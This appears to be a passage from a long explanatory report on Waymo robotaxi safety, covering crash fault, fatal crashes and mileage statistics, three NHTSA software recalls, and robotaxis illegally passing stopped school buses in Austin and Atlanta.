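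The worst example is a crash in October 2025 in which nothing touched the Waymo. A routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder, and stayed there for more than two minutes while four vehicles got around it. An SUV then tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo leaves crashes without contact out of its comparison with human drivers, so under that rule this crash does not count towards its injury-crash rate.

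Understanding AI did not include that crash among the four it classed as mixed or unclear, although it treated the crash as a serious Waymo mistake. The four also exclude two crashes in which a Waymo may have braked needlessly, and one in which a vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped in a no-stopping zone. With all of these included, Waymo arguably contributed to at least eight of the 78 crashes, about one in ten.

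Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. Even if the company were wholly to blame for all eight crashes, its cars would have caused fewer than one injury or airbag crash per 12 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would be involved in about 45 injury crashes over that distance. If they were at fault in only half, they would still have caused more than 20.

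However, the reviewers depended on Waymo's own narratives. They could check some against news reports or photographs, but they usually would not have noticed if a narrative left out a hard stop.

Crashes without a driving error are hard to classify under any method. In May 2025 in Austin, the front left wheel came off a moving Waymo, and the passenger had a minor injury. The software made no error, but this was arguably the crash of the 45 for which Waymo was most clearly responsible, because it runs the fleet.

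Three other crashes in the same review happened when a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing bicycle or scooter. Two of them were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. If fault is assigned by who struck whom, the cyclist may be blamed for riding into the door, and if it is assigned by driving errors, the software is not at fault. The passenger may be legally at fault, but Waymo chose where to stop and designed the alert that warns passengers of approaching traffic. A cyclist who sued Waymo over a door in February 2025 alleged that the car was illegally parked and gave no alert, which Waymo denied. The problem is not unique to driverless cars, as Uber settled a similar lawsuit in 2023.

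Lawyers also disagree about how to judge where a Waymo stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that one test could be whether stopping there was legal, and another whether a taxi would have stopped there. A Waymo in a no-stopping zone could easily fail the first test but pass the second.

Fault for a collision is also separate from what the car does afterwards. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo that was travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car. It is hard to blame the car for running over the foot, but a human driver would have moved off it. Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

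### Serious injuries since June 2026

Waymo's published rates stop at June 2026, but news stories and federal reports describe several serious crashes since then. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on one in Scottsdale that June, and the website has entries on six more.

| Crash | What happened | Seriously hurt | Account |
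|---|---|---|---|
| Scottsdale, June | A speeding SUV hit the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light | SUV driver | Waymo's, in The Machine Record |
| Las Vegas, July | An SUV hit the back of a slowing Waymo, then a pole, then the Waymo again | SUV driver | Waymo's, in The Machine Record |
| Miami Beach, July | A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo | Cyclist | Waymo's, in The Machine Record |
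| Los Angeles, 26 July | A car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo | Pedestrian | Waymo's and press reports, in The Machine Record |
| Los Angeles, September | A speeding SUV crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a slowing Waymo | SUV driver | Waymo's, in The Machine Record |
| Atlanta, October | A speeding car hit an SUV, then a Waymo that had stopped | Two people in the speeding car | Waymo's, in The Machine Record |
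| Phoenix, 16 November | A speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one | Driver of the speeding car | Video, Waymo and local press, in The Machine Record |

In all seven accounts another driver made the first dangerous move, and none of the people with serious injuries was riding in a Waymo. Waymo wrote most of the accounts, which have dates and street names blacked out, and one wrongly places Scottsdale in California. The Phoenix account has better support, because surveillance video shows the two Waymos stopped before the impact. Police said speed may have been a factor, and the crash was still under investigation when Wong (2026) reported it in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*.

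News headlines sometimes assign fault wrongly. After the July crash in Los Angeles, one headline read "Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash" (MyNewsLA, 2026) while police were still investigating. *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports Waymo's account, in which a car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. If that is right, the headline was wrong about both who was critically injured and what injured her.

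### The three deaths

By late August 2026, three people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. All three Waymos were empty.

The first crash happened on a Sunday evening in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, killing a passenger in another car and a dog, and injuring seven people. NBC Bay Area reported that it was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. The Waymo was stopped in the line. According to Waymo's statement to NBC Bay Area, the speeding vehicle hit another car, which then hit the Waymo from behind. KTVU's *Waymo among vehicles hit in deadly 7-car crash in San Francisco* reported that the crash involved seven vehicles.

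The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 a.m. on 14 September 2025. A Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Police were looking for that driver.

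The third was in Dallas on the night of 7 August 2026. Police told FOX 4 that a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo coming the other way (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). He died in hospital. The SUV was going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Waymo had been going 24 mph, detected the man from about 150 feet away and had slowed to 5 mph when his body hit its left rear side. Templeton, who collected these details from police and Waymo, thought contact at that speed was unlikely to have been the main cause of the fatal injuries.

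The ways of assigning fault give different answers for these crashes, though none of them puts the main blame on Waymo:

| | San Francisco | Tempe | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Speeding driver hit the queue | Sought a hit-and-run driver | Nobody at fault |
| Who hit the Waymo | A car pushed into its back | The motorcyclist, from behind | The pedestrian's body, after the SUV hit him |
| Basis for a liability claim against Waymo | None apparent | Weak, unless the Waymo braked needlessly | Weak |
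| Could the Waymo have prevented it? | Almost certainly not | Perhaps, by not slowing | Perhaps, but only with unusual foresight |
| In Waymo's published rates | Yes | Yes | No |

The San Francisco crash is the simplest case because the Waymo was stopped in traffic and had nowhere to go. Under a rule based on who struck whom, the motorcyclist in Tempe was at fault for following too closely, but the hit-and-run driver ran him over. Templeton agreed that Waymo had no legal fault, but pointed out that the car could watch the road behind it and might have abandoned its turn and accelerated when it saw that the motorcycle was not stopping. No court would hold a human driver to that standard. Whether the car should have done this is a reasonable question for engineers, though accelerating would also have been risky with a pedestrian near the driveway.

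Dallas police found nobody at fault, although the SUV was speeding and the man was outside a crosswalk, both traffic violations. Templeton noted that the Waymo detected the man from 150 feet away and could have stopped in about 28 feet, but there were vehicles beside and behind it. If it had kept going at 24 mph, it might have passed the spot before the SUV threw him there. Drivers do not normally stop abruptly because somebody has stepped onto the far side of the road, and Templeton concluded that there was little the car could reliably have done.

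Waymo's count of crashes with a serious injury or worse probably includes the fatal crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. It has three crashes, one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two in San Francisco. It does not include the Dallas death, which happened after the data ended and outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

The driver of the speeding car in the Phoenix crash of 16 November had life-threatening injuries. If the driver dies, this would be the fourth fatal crash, again involving a stationary Waymo.

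### What the mileage can show about deaths

A record with no at-fault deaths still leaves room for some risk, and the mileage determines how much. If Waymo's cars caused fatal crashes at a constant rate *r* per mile, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles would be:

chance of no at-fault fatal crash = e^(−*rm*)

The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 3.0 ÷ *m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, the upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's charts use a two-sided interval, which allows for error at both ends and would put the upper bound at about 1.4.

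The zero holds for the two fatal crashes in those miles if police findings or the crash-by-crash reviews decide the matter. It is less secure for Tempe if one expects a robotaxi to use everything its sensors detect. These are the results under three rules, all for the same mileage:

| Rule | Fatal crashes counted | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal fault | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
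| Tempe counted against Waymo | 1 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Every involvement | 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |

Nationally, one human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash for every 56 million miles, or 1.8 per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate, in the last row, is less than half that, but its upper bound is above the national rate, so two crashes are too few to show a difference.

Comparing Waymo's zero with that 1.8 would be unfair to human drivers, because many of them were not to blame for the fatal crashes they were in. About 1.25 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive. Since each fatal crash kills at least one person and usually has no more than one driver mainly at fault, the human at-fault rate should be below 1.25. If it were 1.0, average human drivers would have about a 7 percent chance of covering Waymo's distance without causing a fatal crash. At 1.25, the chance would be about 3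 percent. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging, but judged against national figures, it is close to what luck could produce.

National figures are also a poor match for Waymo's driving, and Waymo advises against using them for comparison. They include freeways and rural highways, and rural highways tend to be deadlier per mile. The right comparison is the rate at which human drivers cause fatal crashes on the same surface streets, weighted by where and ideally when Waymo drives.

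Waymo does not publish the rate at which human drivers cause fatal crashes. Based on its benchmark for serious crashes, human drivers would be expected to have about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's record of causing no fatal crashes would be statistically significant by the usual test only if human drivers would have caused at least three over that distance, or about one in 19 of the 58. That seems plausible, but it is a guess until somebody separates the deaths from the serious injuries.

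Koopman's method splits each death among the vehicles in the crash, without assigning blame. The Dallas crash involved two vehicles, so it adds half a death to Waymo's earlier share of 0.47. Waymo's current pace implies that it had driven roughly 290 million miles by the night of that crash. That works out to about one death per 300 million miles, compared with one per 80 million nationally. Of the fair comparisons, this is the most favourable to Waymo, but it rests on three crashes and a national average.

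More miles will narrow the range, but slowly. To show that its rate of at-fault deaths was below 0.5 per 100 million miles, half of an assumed human rate of 1.0, Waymo would need to drive about 600 million miles without causing a death. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that total in early 2028. A single at-fault death would raise the requirement to about 950 million miles and delay the date to late 2029, unless the fleet grew.

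## The first three recalls: a towed truck, a utility pole, and gates, 2024 to 2025

The 19 crashes behind Waymo's first three recalls injured nobody, so they do not count towards its published injury rate. Other people caused most of the crashes that do count, but in these 19 a Waymo hit something that its own software had misjudged. The recall reports explain more about what went wrong than the redacted crash narratives usually do.

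### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup travelled at an angle to the truck, with part of it in the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had a rider, both collisions happened at low relative speed, and the damage was minor.

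An automated driving system has to predict where every nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds to plan a path clear of them. A towed vehicle is usually easy to predict because it swings into line behind whatever is pulling it, but the pickup never did. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo explained that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered sharply to one side. Since the pickup was facing backwards, these were its front wheels, and they kept pushing it sideways as it rolled. Waymo wrote that its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" but did not describe the prediction. The software probably predicted that the pickup would straighten out or move off in the direction it was pointing, and either would have cleared the lane. The second Waymo made the same mistake because it ran the same software.

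Waymo told the Phoenix police and the state's public safety department about the crashes the day they happened, and NHTSA four days later. It began updating its cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. After four more discussions with NHTSA, Waymo's Safety Board, an internal committee, decided on 7 February to file a recall report. (The filing misprints the year as 2023.) The recall covered 444 vehicles, all the driverless-capable cars that had run the old software. Waymo stressed in the filing that such a towing arrangement was exceptionally rare, and that it had "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA". This suggests that the agency wanted a recall more than Waymo did.

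### The utility pole

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo on its way to collect a passenger drove into a Phoenix alley lined with wooden utility poles. The poles stood level with the road, with no kerb, and yellow stripes on both sides marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). While pulling over, the car hit a pole at 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

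In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo described two faults that combined to cause the crash. In the first, the perception software, which identifies objects around the car, detected the pole but gave it a low "damage score". Waymo did not define the term, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs some estimate of this kind because braking hard for every leaf or plastic bag would risk rear-end crashes.

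The other fault was in the map. The detailed maps that Waymo's cars carry can include a "hard road edge", which marks where the driveable surface ends. This alley's map had no such edge between the pole and the driveable surface. Waymo's remedy included updates to make sure the map met the company's specifications near poles, which implies that the alley's map had not met them.

For a collision to happen, the pole also had to be in the car's intended path, as it was when the car pulled over, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around. Either a road edge in the map or a higher damage score should have prevented the crash, so either fault alone could have gone unnoticed.

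Waymo updated the software in all affected cars between 29 May and 3 June, and every car had the corrected map by 6 June. The Safety Board decided on the recall on 5 June, and Waymo filed it on 10 June. It covered 672 vehicles, Waymo's whole robotaxi fleet at the time.

### Gates and chains

By then NHTSA was already investigating. On 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash, it had opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system, partly because the cars kept running into gates and chains. Waymo filed a recall for those collisions a year later. The events, mostly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), were these:

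| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2022 | Earliest of seven collisions with gates or chains that NHTSA later cited |
| 28 February 2024 | Earliest of nine more collisions that Waymo later disclosed |
| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 23 May 2024 | NHTSA writes to Waymo, citing the seven collisions |
| 7 November 2024 | Waymo begins to release the corrected software |
| 11 December 2024 | Latest of the nine further collisions |
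| 26 December 2024 | Every affected car has the corrected software |
| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 May 2025 | Date on the recall report |

The recall covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo had more than 1,500 on the road at the time, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and those not recalled had presumably joined the fleet with the new software already installed.

Waymo explained this defect less fully than the other two. It attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded after detection. The software may have detected some barriers too late, as could easily happen with a thin chain across a driveway, and responded wrongly to others. Waymo did not say how many collisions had each cause.

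It also claimed only that the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting such barriers. The 11 December collision happened during the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car already had the update. In July 2025, long after the rollout was complete, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward and touched it at 2 mph, according to the federal crash report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. This shows that the problem had not entirely gone away, though one bump at that speed does not mean the remedy failed.

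NHTSA's original count of seven was too low. At least one of the nine later collisions happened before the agency compiled its list but was not on it. Waymo may have reported that collision in the ordinary way without NHTSA connecting it with the others.

### What "comparative risk" means

While Waymo was fixing the software, it was discussing with NHTSA what the filing called "the evaluation of comparative risk for autonomous vehicles". Waymo did not explain the phrase. The talks were probably about whether NHTSA should judge a fault by the danger it poses or by how often human drivers make the same mistake.

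A defect calls for a recall only if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison is with how often people drive into gates, Waymo could argue that a fleet which does so less often is not defective. NHTSA instead compared the vehicles with a competent driver. In its letter of 23 May, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), it wrote that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

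Comparing the fleet with human drivers could let one with a good overall record keep an easily fixed fault indefinitely. The other test could turn almost any odd collision into a defect, because even competent drivers make occasional careless mistakes.

The comparative test would also have been hard to apply here. Nobody knows how often human drivers hit gates, because a driver who bumps a car-park barrier at walking pace seldom calls the police. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, so the 16 collisions come to roughly one every three million miles, if all of them happened without a human driver. Waymo eventually filed the recall, and the filing does not record whether NHTSA accepted any part of the argument.

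### A formality or a late admission

All three filings reached NHTSA after the whole fleet had the repair, and people disagree about what a recall means in that case. The gap between repair and recall varied a good deal:

| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Vehicles recalled | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |
| Injuries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First collision to recall decision | 58 days | 15 days | 879 days |
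| Recall decision relative to completed repair | 26 days after | 1 day before | 126 days after |

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), its post about the towed pickup, described the recall as a notice to the public about an update already under way, whereas a recall typically tells an owner about a required repair. CleanTechnica's *The Huge Waymo Recall That Wasn’t* (2025) went further, dismissing the gate recall as "no big deal" and such an easy fix as barely newsworthy.

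This view has good practical reasons behind it, since Waymo had no customers to notify and nobody had to take a car anywhere. News coverage can also make these recalls sound more disruptive than they were. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that Waymo had "removed 444 cars from service" in February 2024, but Waymo had said the update did not interrupt its service.

NHTSA takes a stricter view of software updates. In 2021 it asked Tesla why the company had not filed a recall when it updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software to better recognise parked emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any company whose over-the-air update mitigates an unreasonable safety risk must also "timely file" a recall notice. It added that this duty can begin when a company should have known of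 a defect, even if it has not yet formally decided that there is one.

Waymo acted fairly quickly on the first two recalls. It spoke to NHTSA four days after the crashes with the towed pickup, and it took about two weeks to decide on the utility pole recall. The timing of the gate recall is harder to defend. If hitting gates was an unreasonable risk, Waymo had strong grounds to know it by 23 May 2024, when NHTSA cited seven such collisions, and it could have filed then and described the remedy later. Its cars ran for months on software that it later recalled, and the public notice came more than four months after the repair was complete.

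The gate recall seems better read as a late admission of a safety defect than as a concession that helped to end an investigation. If hitting gates was not an unreasonable risk, Waymo had no duty to file. Waymo's wording fits the concession reading, since its Safety Board acted "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations" and did not describe the risk as unreasonable. But those obligations exist only if there is a safety defect, and Waymo reported one in 100 percent of the recalled vehicles. In Waymo's favour, it was already working on a fix when the investigation began, and NHTSA knew about the problem throughout.

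Waymo had five working days after deciding on a recall to file its report. The posted copy of the gate filing is dated seven working days after the Safety Board's decision, but Waymo may have first reported earlier. For the towed-pickup recall, NHTSA (2024) gave a report date of 13 February, three days before the date on the posted filing.

### The rest of the investigation

NHTSA was investigating more than the gates. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2024), listed 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. The list covered crashes in which the Waymo was the only vehicle being driven, including some into parked cars, and incidents in which a Waymo may have broken traffic law. Ten days later the agency sent Waymo a list of 31 incidents, 20 from crash reports under the Standing General Order and 11 from public sources, mostly videos and posts on social media.

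Most of those 11 involved no collision. In San Francisco, people had filmed or described Waymos driving in the opposing lane to pass vulnerable road users, using a Muni transit lane, and blocking a road near a detour at a freeway entrance. One Waymo drove through an unpaved area during roadworks. In Phoenix, on the day the investigation opened, another repeatedly left its lane while following a tree on a trailer. Waymo had finished its update for towed vehicles four months earlier, though a tree on a trailer was a different problem from a pickup towed at an angle. The list also included the utility pole crash, identified by a video link because NHTSA did not yet have a crash report number for it.

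The agency asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions in each incident and to hand over video, including footage of any remote assistance. It also wanted renderings of where the car had planned to go and where it had expected other road users to go. On 11 June it widened the inquiry in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) to every case Waymo knew of, from July 2021 to June 2024, of three kinds of behaviour:

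- hitting a stationary object or vehicle in a way that caused damage or injury, or reasonably could have
- responding wrongly to signs, signals, cones and other traffic controls, which for this purpose included gates and chains on private property
- driving in a way that probably broke traffic law, such as using the wrong lane or ignoring a police officer's directions

It asked how the software handles normally stationary objects that are moving, such as a load on a trailer. It also asked for Waymo's mileage by month and area, with and without a human supervisor.

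NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025, after 14 months, without further action. By then it had identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to Asianet Newsable (2025) and *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The June letter had asked for every case over three years and the fleet was growing, so the increase from 31 does not by itself show that Waymo's driving had worsened. The other 258 incidents were not crashes, so they would not appear in the federal crash data.

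The agency based its decision on its data analysis and the recalls for the pole and the gates, according to *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025). A Waymo spokesperson said the company was pleased that the case had closed. But the two recalls dealt only with poles and barriers, not with driving in opposing lanes or construction zones, or hitting parked cars. Waymo may have improved these behaviors in routine updates, which need no public filing unless they correct a safety defect. Later in 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether Waymo's cars obeyed traffic law, this time around stopped school buses.

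## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When a school bus in the United States stops for children, its driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the arm folds back. On an undivided road, the rule applies in both directions because a child may cross to the far side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking where the bus driver cannot see them.

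On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo with no safety operator aboard approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then turned briefly right to clear the bus's front corner, swung left across the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It passed the crossing arm, with students getting off nearby, and then the stop arm. A local station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

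NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The only incident it listed was the one in the Atlanta video. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency concluded from this and its talks with the company that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". Within weeks, a Texas school district sent evidence of other such incidents.

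### Nineteen cases in Austin

The Austin Independent School District has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The cameras film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. Under a city ordinance, the vehicle's registered owner, which is Waymo for its robotaxis, gets the citation by post. The district recorded 19 cases involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

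On 5 November 2025, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behave around school buses, according to emails described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district replied on 20 November in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district had counted an average of 1.5 violations a week since the start of term, and five violations had occurred after Waymo's assurance. In one of these, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

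Waymo began installing the update on 5 November, the date of its letter, and finished on 17 November. All 19 cases happened by 14 November, so the five cars in the later cases may still have had the old software. If Waymo's letter did not mention a gradual rollout, the district had good reason to think the update had failed.

Four days later, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's police said Waymo refused to halt operations, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

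The refusal was defensible at first, because the district was asking Waymo to leave the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and by then every car had the update. But Waymo sets its own operating conditions and could have offered something narrower, such as keeping its cars off streets where buses stop. The case for doing so grew stronger on 1 December, when another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. District police said that in one of the cases, a bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it.

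### Why a stopped car moved off again

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, eight days after Topka's email. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system. The company explained the fault in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated 10 December.

Waymo's cars have features to keep them from holding up what the company calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. To get out of the way of a city bus that is trying to pull out, for example, the software has to predict what the bus is about to do.

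On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend, and it installed this version widely in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes led a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo did not describe the faulty predictions, but the software may have expected the bus to pull away at any moment, as buses at a stop usually do.

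The courtesy features were in the software before August, and Waymo says they caused this behaviour only in combination with the new prediction method. Faults like this are hard to find in testing because a change to prediction affects every manoeuvre that depends on it. The case supports Koopman's argument that a company should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since an update made the whole fleet worse at obeying a basic traffic law without causing a collision.

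The filing includes this chronology:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it broadly |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September | Earliest of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
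| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 14 November | Latest of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

After the fix, the software no longer puts making way for another vehicle above staying stopped for a school bus. The same update included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not list. Waymo decided on the recall 71 days after the first known case and 15 days after the repair was complete, much sooner than in the recall for gates and chains.

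It is unclear whether the first case in Waymo's chronology is the Atlanta incident. The dates match, but Waymo wrote that it found the case through its own monitoring and that the car had slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had stopped. If they are the same event, Waymo's phrase "proceeded before the school bus had retracted its stop arm" is a very mild description of a car that drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off. If they are different events, Waymo's chronology omits the incident that started the federal investigation.

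The August software does not seem to explain every violation. Austin recorded 19 by 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. Austin's count starts in August, so some of the other cases may have happened before Waymo installed the new version widely, or they may have had another cause. Waymo also wrote that its engineers had been looking into "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, which implies that its cars had sometimes done this before.

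Waymo conceded in the filing that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision compared with staying put, but added that the car's sensors could still fully detect people. That probably makes a Waymo less dangerous than a distracted human who passes the same bus. It does less to protect a child who runs out from behind the bus, because no sensor on the car can see through the bus. The law makes drivers wait partly for that reason.

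Waymo publicly presented the recall as its own choice. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," the company said in a statement quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025).

### Violations after the fix

The Austin cameras kept recording violations. In December, Waymo tested its software with the district, using two Waymo cars and seven buses. The district then recorded "another two or three violations", according to Ekbatani. On 14 January 2026, a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. By the middle of that month, the district had recorded 24 violations in total.

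Days after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, Education Week (2026) reported slightly different figures, with 23 incidents in Austin, nine in Atlanta since May 2025 and none documented by the Los Angeles schools. Los Angeles may have had no incidents or fewer ways of detecting them.

The higher Austin figure implies five violations between the end of the rollout and mid-January. Thanksgiving and the winter break took up about three of those eight weeks, so the rate was roughly one violation per school week, compared with 1.5 before the fix. The numbers are small and the fleet may have grown, so the fix may have helped more than this suggests. But violations continued even though Waymo had reported the fault as corrected in every car.

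### The wrong answer from remote assistance

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in detail one of the later cases, in which the car stopped correctly and a human then gave it the wrong information.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turn lane and no central divider, so traffic both ways had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

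The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited for a reply, a fourth car passed in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and none crashed.

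Press accounts have described the scene inaccurately. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), for example, placed the Waymo behind the bus, but it was facing the bus from the opposite side of the road.

The fault that Waymo recalled does not seem to explain this case. Under that fault, a car drove on because its software calculated that it was in the way, while this car waited for an answer from an agent in Michigan. The agent did not drive the car, but the agent's answer determined what the car did next. A safer design would keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the agent answers. The NTSB has not yet described what the sensors detected or why the software requested help.

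The question was also badly worded because it asked two things at once. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and both were wrong. The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see, how long they had to answer, or whether anyone checks such answers.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about remote assistance around stopped school buses before the East Oltorf Street case. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency told Waymo to describe the role of this assistance and the criteria the software or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident. The letter defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which seems broad enough to cover the remote staff's tools. Waymo's answer was due on 20 January, eight days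 after the case.

The case also lends some support to Cummings's complaint about remote assistance. Bad advice from remote staff affects Waymo's crash rates only when it leads to a crash, and no one outside the company knows how often they answer a question wrongly.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its investigation also covers the other Austin cases, and the Austin district and Waymo are both parties to it. The board intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would mean between early 2027 and early 2028.

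### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, about three quarters of Waymo's fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is 172 fewer vehicles than Waymo recalled, perhaps because some have since left service.

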